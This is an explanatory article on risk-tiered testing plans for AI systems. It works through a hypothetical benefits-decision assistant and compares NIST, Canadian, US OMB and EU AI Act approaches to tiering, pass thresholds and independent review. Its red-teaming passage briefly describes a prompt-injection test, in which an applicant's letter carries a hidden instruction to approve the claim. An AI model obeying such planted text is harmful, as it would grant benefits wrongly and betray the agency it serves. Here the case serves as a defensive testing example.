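# Risk-Tiered Testing Plans for AI Systems: Test Sets, Adversarial Tests and Human Fail-Safes

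## What a risk-tiered testing plan is

A risk-tiered testing plan bases the amount of testing an AI system receives on how much harm the system could do. The organisation that builds or uses the system first assigns it to a risk tier based on the possible harm, and the tier determines how testers must examine it. The plan is written before testing starts and lists what the testers will examine, how, who will do the work, at which stage, and what result will count as a pass.

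Much of the practice comes from older kinds of software. In *AI Red Teaming*, an article for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Spring and Bawa argue that AI testing is a branch of software testing, a discipline with more than forty years of experience. Designers of safety-critical software, such as the programs that help a car brake, already set safety margins according to what would happen if the system lost control.

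### Two tools and one checklist

A hypothetical government agency has two AI tools. One reads 200,000 disability benefit applications a year and recommends approval, refusal or referral for a closer look. A caseworker then decides each case with the recommendation on screen. The other tool drafts summaries of staff meetings, which the chair corrects before sending them out.

If the agency puts both through the same checklist of a hundred sample inputs, a privacy form and a manager's signature, the summary tool probably gets more checking than it needs and the assistant gets far too little. A fault that affects one application in a hundred has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred samples (0.99^100 is about 0.37), yet it would affect some 2,000 applications a year. Some faults are even harder to find. Spring and Bawa give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that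 caused several deaths in 1986 because of a race condition in its software, meaning that operations could run in the wrong order. Such errors occur unpredictably and are hard to reproduce, so a short round of routine checks can easily miss them.

A longer checklist for everybody would not solve the problem. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why. As systems grow more complex, the combinations of components and situations that someone might want to test multiply, while the organisation's time and money stay limited. The weeks testers spend on meeting summaries leave them less time to test refusals.

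A shared checklist also tends to contain the wrong questions. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), which describes a NIST research programme on measuring AI risk, gives the example of a filter that blocks the word "death". The filter may stop a message about suicide, but it also stops one about the death of a star. People applying for disability benefit have good reason to write about death, pain and drugs, so a check that suits a general chatbot could do them real harm.

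### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Harm is what somebody suffers, such as an injury or a loss of money or rights. The assistant creates several hazards, including leaks of medical records and approvals for people who do not qualify. The most serious hazard for applicants is that the assistant recommends refusal for someone who is eligible. That recommendation becomes a harm if the caseworker follows it and the applicant goes without the money, perhaps for the months that an appeal takes.

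Risk combines the two things that matter about such an event. Schwartz and colleagues use the definition in NIST's general framework for AI risk, which joins the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. In its simplest form:

risk = probability × severity

Some assumed figures show how this works for the assistant. Say that 120,000 of the 200,000 applicants are eligible, that the assistant recommends refusal for 1% of them, and that caseworkers notice and correct half of those errors. The number of eligible people whom the agency refuses because of the assistant is then

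120,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.5) = 600 a year.

These 600 refusals are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. No single test could produce this figure, because the 1% describes the assistant and the 50% describes caseworkers under the conditions in which they use it. The agency has to measure each separately.

The summary tool may well make mistakes more often than the assistant. If one draft in ten gets a date or a name wrong, its error rate is ten times the assistant's, but the risk is small because each mistake usually takes only a minute to correct. However, multiplying frequency by severity can give many trivial errors the same total as one ruined life, so it is wise to show the severity next to the total.

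High accuracy also does not establish that risk is low. Schwartz and colleagues measure performance and risk separately, since a system can do its job well and still contribute to harm. An assistant that is wrong about 2,000 of 200,000 applications is 99% accurate. At that accuracy, the errors could all be approvals of people who do not qualify, which would lose the agency money, or they could all be refusals of people who do, which would leave 2,000 disabled people depending on a caseworker to notice.

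### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

People in the field often don't distinguish between testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or they use the abbreviation TEVV for all four. NIST's outline separates them, which is useful because each term serves a different purpose.

Evaluation, the broadest of these, means using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets a documented set of criteria. For example, an agency might compare three suppliers' assistants against its own requirements.

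Verification means evaluating a system against its specification. If the contract requires the assistant to cite a legal rule with every refusal it recommends, the supplier verifies the assistant by checking that it does.

Validation evaluates a product against its intended use. Here the agency would find out whether the assistant helps its own caseworkers reach correct decisions about its own applicants. A product can pass verification and fail validation. For example, if the contract doesn't mention that many doctors send handwritten letters, the assistant could meet every clause while misreading much of the evidence.

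Testing is one of several evaluation methods. It measures a precisely specified characteristic by a procedure that others can repeat. For example, the agency might run 2,000 old applications with known correct outcomes and count how many the assistant gets right, or send it a thousand applications at once to see whether it can handle the load. Interviews with caseworkers also help evaluate the assistant, but they are not tests in this sense.

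NIST points out that a model's developer may not know how customers will use it, while customers, who do know, lack the developer's technical insight. A supplier can verify its own product but cannot validate it without knowing the agency's work, so the agency should not accept the supplier's results as a substitute for its own.

### The model and the system

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a large language model that produces text. The system is the model and everything built around it. In the benefits assistant, that includes the scanner software, the database of legal rules, the written instructions to the model, and the screen where the caseworker sees the result.

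Tests of the model alone can miss failures of the system. Suppose the scanner drops the second page of a medical report. The model reads the remaining page correctly, finds no proof of disability and recommends refusal. The model would pass every test of its reading ability, but an eligible applicant would still face refusal. NIST gives a similar example from security, in which an organisation that examines only the model learns little about the system's security because it has left out the infrastructure.

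Engineers usually manage complexity by testing each part and then testing how the parts fit together. This works less well with AI, because a model's behaviour and its effects on the software that depends on it can be hard to predict. The agency therefore needs to test the whole assistant, in the form that caseworkers will use, as well as its parts.

### The stages a plan covers

Testing begins before the system can run. According to NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework that the agency is now revising, risk management ideally starts in planning and design and continues throughout the system's life. The chapter also recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. For the benefits assistant, the stages might look like this.

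| Stage | What happens | Evidence to gather |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The agency decides what the assistant may recommend and who has the final word | A list of hazards, a risk tier, and pass marks that the agency sets in advance |
| Data | Staff collect past applications and decisions | Coverage of different disabilities; checks on whether the old decisions were right |
| Build | The supplier assembles and adjusts the assistant | Small, frequent tests, including reruns of earlier failures |
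| Pre-release | The supplier freezes a version | Full tests of that version, with caseworkers taking part |
| Limited release | One office uses the assistant on some live applications | Comparison with similar cases that staff handle without it |
| Full operation | All offices use it | Trends in refusals, appeals and reversed decisions |
| Change | A new model, application form or legal rule arrives | New tests of whatever the change could affect |
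| Retirement | The agency switches the assistant off | Proof that staff can absorb the work and that records survive for appeals |

The summary tool goes through the same stages, but several can be very brief. One team might try it for a week, and after that, staff complaints would serve as monitoring.

The later rows matter because test results go out of date. NIST calls evaluation results "time-bound" and considers the problem particularly pronounced in AI, where the surroundings change and sometimes the system does too. For example, a new legal definition of disability could make last year's excellent score irrelevant even if the software stayed the same.

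### Three sources of evidence

Most of the evidence in a plan comes from evaluation sets, adversarial tests and trials with people. Schwartz and colleagues built the ARIA programme on roughly the same three parts, which they call model testing, red teaming and field testing.

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. For the assistant, it might hold several thousand old applications whose correct outcome experts have established. Running them gives an error rate, and because the cases stay the same, the agency can compare this month's version with last month's more cleanly than it could with attacks or trials. But Schwartz and colleagues note that the usual benchmark datasets are static and backward-looking, and that they test the model in isolation. Scores can also be inflated by contamination, which means that the test cases were in the model's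 training data, so it can score far better than it would on new cases.

Adversarial testing uses inputs or situations that testers choose in order to make the system fail. The red team is the people or programs that play the attacker or the careless user. They might submit a letter with a hidden instruction to approve the claim, or bury the decisive diagnosis on page nine of a hospital file. If the system fails, the test shows that the failure is possible and how to cause it, even if the agency's archive contains no such case. It reveals little about how often the failure would happen in ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues add that red teaming, because it is adversarial, cannot on its own give a complete picture of the risks or benefits.

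Trials with people show what happens after the system produces an output. The output has no effect until someone sees it, makes sense of it and acts on it, and Schwartz and colleagues regard it as only the first step in that chain. Only a trial can show whether a caseworker who has already handled forty files that afternoon still opens the medical report or simply accepts the recommendation. But trials are slow, and if they involve live applications, real applicants bear the consequences of any mistake.

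These sources can give very different results for the same product. In a pilot of the ARIA programme, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe, five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The television chatbot's scores rose across the same three tests, from 2.29 to 3.55 to 4.29. Anyone relying on model testing alone would have worried about the meal planner and thought the chatbot fairly safe.

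These results come from a small, early exercise. The model tests used short scripts, with only three prompts for television and eight for meals, and scores cannot be compared between applications that did different tasks. Still, each application's scores differ enough between tests to discourage relying on one kind of test. In all three examples the combined score equals the worst result, so a good result in one test cannot offset a bad one in another. Users' impressions could also mislead. The meal planner's risk score was 2.03 from field testers' questionnaires and 3.56 from annotators who read the conversations, although the two groups answered different questions. Caseworkers' satisfaction would therefore be weak evidence that the benefits assistant is safe.

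### Who asks for such plans

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, but these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in service by then have until 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. The European Commission expected the first supporting standards in 2026. Suppliers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has reviewed and formally referenced the standards. American standards are voluntary and at an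 earlier stage. NIST lists its general testing standard as a draft outline, while its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, offers a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. US federal agencies, however, already face a binding rule that gave them until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, including testing before deployment, or end those uses. When FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies about their progress, some had met the requirements, a few appeared to have missed the deadline, and others still had work to finish or had moved uses into a different class.

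## How a system is placed in a risk tier

An organisation that puts a system in too low a tier can test it too little even if it completes every test in its plan. Organisations usually choose the tier before they have much evidence of how the system behaves. To assign a tier, some governments score the answers to a questionnaire and others look up the intended use in a list, while the companies that build the most capable models measure what a model can do.

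### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as the refusal of a benefit. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (measures that reduce the risk), worth up to 77 points. The table breaks down the risk points and gives assumed scores for the benefits assistant.

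| Area | Questions | Maximum | Assistant (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including how vulnerable the clients are | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System, including who built it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm, including whether staff can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and so on | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data, including personal information | 16 | 55 | 26 |
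| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The percentage of the maximum gives the level. Level I (little or no impact) runs to 25%, Level II (moderate) to 50%, Level III (high) to 75% and Level IV (very high) to 100%. The assistant's result is

95 ÷ 169 = 56%, which is Level III.

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of the 77, then takes 15% off its raw score. If the agency does so, the result becomes

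95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%, which is Level II.

The difference matters to applicants because it determines whether a human must make the final decision. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must do so at Levels III and IV, but a system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments that followed in June 2025, keeps this division but adds that people must be able to override the system at the lower levels. The Secretariat's May 2026 instructions for the questionnaire still list human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level. So if the agency fills in its mitigation answers well, it could lose the obligation to have a caseworker decide each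 refusal.

This seems to contradict another statement in the same instructions, that putting the required measures in place "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". The two can be reconciled only narrowly. The statement concerns the measures that the directive requires once a project has its level, while the deduction depends on answers in the questionnaire. Departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, so safeguards they add in between can count towards the deduction in the second assessment, which is the final one.

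The deduction moves any project with a raw score between roughly 51% and 59% from Level III to Level II, and any project between 76% and 88% from Level IV to Level III. It also gives credit for safeguards before anyone has shown that they work. Some of the mitigation points come from consultations and privacy measures, which are useful but don't help an eligible applicant whom the assistant would refuse. A testing plan would do better to set the tier from the raw score and count safeguards when estimating residual risk, where test results can show how much they help.

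Adding up points also lets low-risk answers about data offset high-risk answers about harm. A project with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is only Level II, although no real project would have quite that profile. NIST's pilot avoided this problem by using the worst of its three test results as the combined score. A questionnaire could do something similar by setting a minimum level for certain harms. For example, any system that could contribute to someone losing income could start at Level III.

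### Who answers, and what they know

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. For example, the agency's team may not yet know how long the effects of a wrong refusal last or how well the assistant handles rare conditions. If full answers would have added 12 of the 95 points, the raw score falls to 83, or 49%, and the assistant is placed in Level II without any mitigation. The second assessment should correct this if the team has learned the answers by then. But at both stages, the rule favors a team that has done little research over one that has looked hard for problems. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score until there is evidence for a lower one.

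Known answers also depend on who completes the assessment, which under the directive is the senior official responsible for the programme. For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials who oversee the process. They acknowledged that assessments vary in quality, and said that departments do not have to work with the central team, though doing so tends to improve the result. Early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff may know little about law or human rights.

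In one example of self-classification, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) assessed its AI assistant for federal pay cases in a published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*. The assistant advises the staff who correct pay errors, beginning with cases more than a year old. PSPC answered that its clients were particularly vulnerable, which added 3 points, but that the stakes of the decisions were not very high, which added none. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", for 1 point, explaining that the tool could save costs and resolve more cases. It rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate impact", explaining that staff would have less repetitive work.

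Both explanations describe the benefits if the assistant works, but leave out the hazard that a tier ought to reflect, which is that a public servant's pay stays wrong because the assistant gave bad advice. Elsewhere in the form, the department argued that staff check every recommendation and can correct wrong transactions, so the harm may well be smaller than the subject suggests. Still, an outside reader would probably have asked for a better reason before accepting that pay errors have almost no economic impact.

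The department had a raw score of 54 and 38 mitigation points. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 and 46, so the mitigation score was 83% and the deduction applied. The deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46, or from 43% to 37% of the maximum, which is Level II either way. Points from different versions of the tool are not comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one Employment Insurance tool show 30 points and Level I, while those for a similar tool show 27 points and Level II. The lower score probably received the higher level because the maximum changed, so anyone comparing systems should record the percentage and version alongside the score.

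Publication lets outsiders find such weaknesses, but they need reasons as well as scores. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's visa triage system, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in that system's assessment called for a long written explanation, so readers can see which answers the department chose but often have to guess why.

### Lists of uses and their exceptions

Classifying a system is easier with a list, because people need only decide whether the system's use is on it. The US government works this way. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21, sorts AI into two classes. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain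 interests, including civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to housing, employment or critical government services. All other AI is exempt from the memorandum's minimum practices.

OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Deciding on applications for critical benefits is one of them, so the presumption would cover the assistant if the agency were American. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, but doesn't need prior approval from anyone outside the agency. The chief AI officer gives OMB the explanation on request, may reopen the question at any time, and must normally ensure that the agency publishes a summary.

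Most disputes are likely to concern the words "a principal basis". They appear in both the list and the definition, so an agency's AI falls outside both if the agency can show it is not a principal basis. The benefits agency might argue that caseworkers rely on the medical evidence and only glance at the recommendation. Human oversight alone does not settle the question, because OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without it. But OMB also recognises that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the outcome.

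An experiment could help show how much the recommendation influences caseworkers. The agency would give two groups of caseworkers the same old files, show one group a recommendation to approve and the other a recommendation to refuse, and compare their decisions. If the first group refused 20% of the files and the second refused 45%, it would be hard to argue that the recommendation was a minor influence. High agreement between caseworkers and the assistant in normal work would be much weaker evidence of influence, because both might be right.

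The European Union's AI Act also uses lists, and its exceptions are more detailed. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, policing and migration. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits. The duties for those systems do not start until December 2027, but an agency buying an assistant now can tell which tier it would fall into.

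A provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6 allows this exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their health or economic situation. The benefits assistant profiles people and also recommends an outcome, so it would remain high-risk. The provider must document its reasons before putting an exempted system on the market. National authorities can reclassify a system they believe the provider misclassified, and can fine a provider that misclassified one to avoid the rules.

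OMB and Canada also treat pilots differently. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it, participants can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. Canada covers a pilot as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canadian rule suits the benefits assistant better, because wrongly losing an income harms an applicant even if the trial lasts only six weeks.

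### What happened at the US deadline

Signs of uneven classification appeared well before 3 April 2026, the deadline for the minimum practices. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) looked at about 20 compliance plans and found that some agencies had more elaborate procedures than others for deciding what was high-impact. For example, the Department of Energy had set up a working group that wrote a checklist, while the Department of Transportation had a committee to advise on effects on safety and rights.

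After the deadline, FedScoop reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had changed an AI-powered records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy had done the same with two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which exempted them from the requirements. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

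These changes may have been correct. A general office assistant that drafts emails is hardly a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and the original label could have been overcautious. But the timing raises doubts, because changing a label takes far less work than an impact assessment and an independent review. The published inventories revealed the changes, but readers could judge them better if each came with the test results or limits on use that justified it.

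The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped anything that didn't comply. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although its inventory showed monitoring procedures still in progress and no completed independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories, so outsiders couldn't tell what they had done.

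Agencies made little visible use of waivers, which are another way to avoid the minimum practices. A chief AI officer may waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would, on balance, increase the risk to people's safety or rights, or would hinder the agency's essential work too much. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year. None of the 2025 compliance plans confirmed an approved waiver. By April 2026, FedScoop had found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classed that tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

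A waiver requires more paperwork than reclassification, but it keeps the system in its original class and records the missing safeguard. It is therefore the more honest choice for an agency that accepts the risk rating but cannot meet a requirement. If almost no agencies use waivers but some move systems out of the high-impact class shortly before a deadline, an auditor should start with those systems.

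### Measured capability as a tier

Several companies that develop the most capable general models set tiers by what a model could help somebody do, because customers will find thousands of uses for the same model, too many to list in advance. These companies define a capability threshold before testing, test the model against it, and apply stricter safeguards if the model reaches the threshold or comes too close.

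The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds in areas including biology and cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. High models require adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development.

When capability tests determine the tier, the developer doesn't know the tier until testing is over, whereas in a use-based plan the tier determines which tests to run. The developer therefore has to run a minimum set of capability tests on every new model, even those it expects to be harmless. The tier may also be too low if testers give the model too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions, because the model may then fail a task that a determined attacker could get it to complete.

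Anthropic handled that uncertainty cautiously when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for its third safety level, but it applied that level's stricter protections because it could no longer rule this out. The Canadian questionnaire treats uncertainty in the opposite way. The cautious rule makes more sense wherever an underestimate could cause serious harm, although some systems will get stricter protections than they turn out to need.

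The agency should ask its supplier for the model's capability ratings and then assign its own tier for benefits work, because capability tiers are no substitute for classifying the use. A model with no dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking can still misread a medical report and recommend refusing benefits. A model with exceptional hacking skills might read applications very well, and those skills would matter to the agency mainly if the assistant could run code or reach other systems on its network.

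### One tool, several uses

Whether the meeting tool from the previous section falls within the scope of Canada's directive depends on how it is used. In Canada's guide, a summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues is out of scope, and summaries of ordinary staff meetings would seem to be as well. But a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility is within scope. If a caseworker uses the meeting tool to summarize an applicant's hospital file, the tool comes within scope without an update, a purchase or any decision by management.

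An AI system that only summarises records can still affect a decision. Veterans Affairs Canada uses one to summarise the medical and service records in disability benefit applications, according to its *Claim Summary Tool* page. The department emphasises that the tool doesn't determine eligibility and that employees always make the final decision. The department still completed an assessment of the tool, which it published in February as its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026). If a summary left out the only specialist's letter linking an injury to military service, the application could be refused, just as it could be after a bad recommendation. The tool links its summaries to the original documents, but this helps only if the decision maker follows the links.

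For this reason, each use of a tool should have its own tier. The agency could register "summaries of staff meetings" in the low tier and block the tool from opening applicants' files. If it also wants staff to use the tool on those files, it would register that use separately in a higher tier and test it accordingly. If the agency cannot separate the uses by technical means, the tool needs the tier of the most harmful use that staff are likely to make of it, because a written ban is weak protection when each caseworker can save an hour by ignoring it.

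### Small harms in large numbers

Most tiering methods focus on what could happen to one person. This makes sense for grave harms, but it can miss a minor fault that affects thousands of people. Suppose the benefits assistant needlessly refers 5% of applications for a closer look, and each referral adds three weeks. For one applicant, the delay is brief and reversible, as impacts at Canada's lowest level typically are. Across 200,000 applications a year, it affects 10,000 people and adds a total of 30,000 weeks of waiting.

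The Secretariat mentions high service volumes as a reason to review an assessment more often, but doesn't include them among the risk areas it describes. A tiering rule can account for volume by rating each hazard on how badly it could hurt one person and on how much harm it would cause in a year at the expected volume. The more serious rating would set the tier. Multiplying the two ratings would again let trivial errors outweigh severe harm to one person, or the reverse.

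Averages can also hide concentrated harm. If the 10,000 delays fell mostly on applicants with rare diseases, or on people whose doctors write by hand, the rate in those groups would be much higher than the 5% average. Because one system reads every application, a single flaw can disadvantage the same group in every office. Caseworkers also have prejudices and blind spots, but these are less likely to be the same across the country.

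### Two tiers or four

The best argument for two tiers is that people can apply them consistently. There is only one boundary, so managers can remember what lies on each side, and any dispute is about which side a system belongs on. Four tiers have three boundaries, and which side of one a system lands on may depend mainly on how a team interpreted a question. In the Canadian calculation, a difference of 10 points out of 169 moves a system's score by about 6 percentage points, and a self-completed questionnaire probably isn't always more accurate than that.

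In a two-tier system, much depends on the single boundary between the tiers. A US agency that moves a use out of the high-impact class no longer has to follow any of the minimum practices for it, which increases the temptation to move it. The high-impact class also covers uses as different as medical diagnosis, vehicle control and loan decisions. Canada can require more reviewers and more senior approval as the level rises. With two tiers, an agency has to choose between requirements that are too heavy for the mildest high-impact uses and ones that are too light for the most serious.

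For an organisation with a few dozen systems, two tiers are probably enough if it also adds tests for individual hazards. The benefits assistant would go in the upper tier because it can contribute to someone losing an income, and it would also be tested for hidden instructions because it reads letters from strangers. A government with hundreds of systems would benefit more from four tiers, because it must divide scarce expert reviewers among its systems. In either case, an extra tier is useful only if it changes the tests, reviewers or approvals.

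### Reviewing the low ratings

Canadian and American rules both require more independent review once a system has a high rating. Under Canada's draft amendments, outside experts would review the impact assessment as well as the system, but only from Level II upwards. OMB requires an independent reviewer within the agency to check the impact assessment of a high-impact use. If an owner wrongly puts a system in the lowest class, it therefore avoids review by the people most likely to notice the mistake.

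Someone outside the project should review low ratings before they take effect. For the meeting tool, a reviewer might need less than an hour to read a one-page description, ask which files the tool can open, and agree to the rating. The reviewer should also be able to raise the tier without the project team's consent, because the team can easily ignore advice when a launch date is near.

Checking a random sample of low-rated systems takes less work than checking them all, but it is less reliable than it may appear. If an agency has 40 low-rated systems and four deserve a higher tier, a random sample of ten will miss all four about 30% of the time. A better approach is to review every low-rated system that touches applicants' files or affects a decision about a person, and to sample only the rest. Every reclassification from high to low also deserves review, because someone has already seen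 a reason for concern.

The public can help check risk ratings if it can see them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses Canada's first federal AI register, which covers 409 systems in 42 institutions. The register fields it describes include each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, but not its impact level. Adding the level, the date of the last assessment and a short reason for the rating would let a benefits lawyer or an applicant question a rating that looks too low.

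## What each tier must test and what counts as a pass

A risk tier affects testing only when someone turns it into a list of tests, each with an acceptance criterion, which is the threshold a result must meet for the system to pass. The simplest approach is to give higher tiers more tests, but at least five aspects of testing can increase with the tier, and they require different amounts of resources and catch different faults.

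A higher tier can require tests for more hazards. For the meeting tool, the agency might test only for invented facts and leaks of confidential remarks. For the benefits assistant, it also has to test for wrongful refusals and approvals, hidden instructions in letters, needless delays, and worse results for people with rare conditions. The threshold can also be stricter, going from an error in one summary out of ten to a wrongful refusal in one case out of a thousand. Testers can make the tests more realistic by moving from clean typed samples to scanned files, and then to caseworkers with a full day's work. The tester can be more independent, from the developer to a colleague on another team to an outside expert. The person who accepts the remaining risk can be more senior, from a team leader to the head of the agency.

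A plan should set each of these separately, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A thousand extra cases add little if the supplier chose them all, and an outside tester will miss the scanner faults if every test file is typed.

### Aircraft software and industrial safety systems

Two older schemes raise the requirements in different ways. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011, has five levels based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, such as having tests for every requirement. Some objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the author must check the work.

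| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Level C has 36 more objectives than Level D. Level A has only two more than Level B, but it requires an independent check for twelve more objectives than Level B does. Some tests also become more thorough. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code, while at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

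DO-178C sets no permitted failure rate for software. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, sets one for safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. The rate depends on which of four safety integrity levels applies. A function that is needed only occasionally must fail fewer than one in 10 of the times it is needed at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. The required independence of the assessor also rises with the level, from one independent person at level 1 to an independent organisation at level 4.

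The list of objectives, with a mark against those that need an independent checker, carries over to AI almost unchanged, but code coverage does not. Although running every line of the program around a language model shows that the program works, the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so no line of code shows why it recommends a refusal.

The requirements are also harder to write. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, contrasts general-purpose AI with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. That program has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so its tests are fairly simple to specify. The benefits assistant is somewhere in between, since it has one job but reads whatever applicants and their doctors write.

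The agency can borrow IEC 61508's idea of giving each safeguard a failure limit. The caseworker's check is a kind of safety function, and each wrong recommendation is a demand on it. If caseworkers catch half of the wrong refusals, as the earlier example assumed, the check fails on half of its demands and falls far short of even level 1.

The failure rates transfer less well. Parts of a pressure sensor wear out more or less at random, so engineers can estimate their failure rate from many identical parts. An AI model tends to repeat a mistake on similar files, so its error rate depends on which files it receives. Even for ordinary software, IEC 61508 relies heavily on prescribed development and testing techniques, because software doesn't wear out and its faults come from design.

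### Thresholds in European rules

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. For the assistant, the metric could be the share of applications that end in a wrongful refusal, and the threshold could be one in 1,000. Setting the threshold beforehand is important because a team that has already seen a result of 1.4 in 1,000 can easily persuade itself that a threshold of 1.5 is reasonable.

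Article 9 gives no figures, and the standard expected to support it probably will not either. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft (prEN 18228) that the European standards bodies put out for comment in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It also has clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions, and test monitoring and reporting.

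The standard sets no pass threshold, understandably, because it would be hard to choose one figure for everything from marking exams to controlling borders. But this lets a provider choose a threshold that its product already meets. Two providers could both follow the standard while one accepts ten times as many wrongful refusals as the other. The agency should therefore write its own threshold into the contract.

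The draft has one process for setting criteria for residual risk and another for the overall residual risk. The agency needs both, because if it allowed each of six hazards to harm up to 200 applicants a year, and each harmed 150, every hazard would pass although the total could reach 900 people. The draft covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and CEN-CENELEC excludes risks to the organisation itself. Wrongful refusals clearly fall within this scope, but the agency would need a criterion from elsewhere for the money it loses on wrongful approvals.

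### Who tests, who reviews and who signs

Canada requires outside reviews from Level II upwards. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two independent reports at Level IV. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review.

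They begin by checking the impact level against the evidence. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. This gives some protection against the generous self-assessments described in the previous section.

The review may not include an independent test. Reviewers assess the department's documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs" and get access to the model "where possible". An expert could therefore approve the benefits assistant without anyone outside the project running an application through it. For a high-tier system, an independent team should at least repeat the test for wrongful refusals on cases it chose itself.

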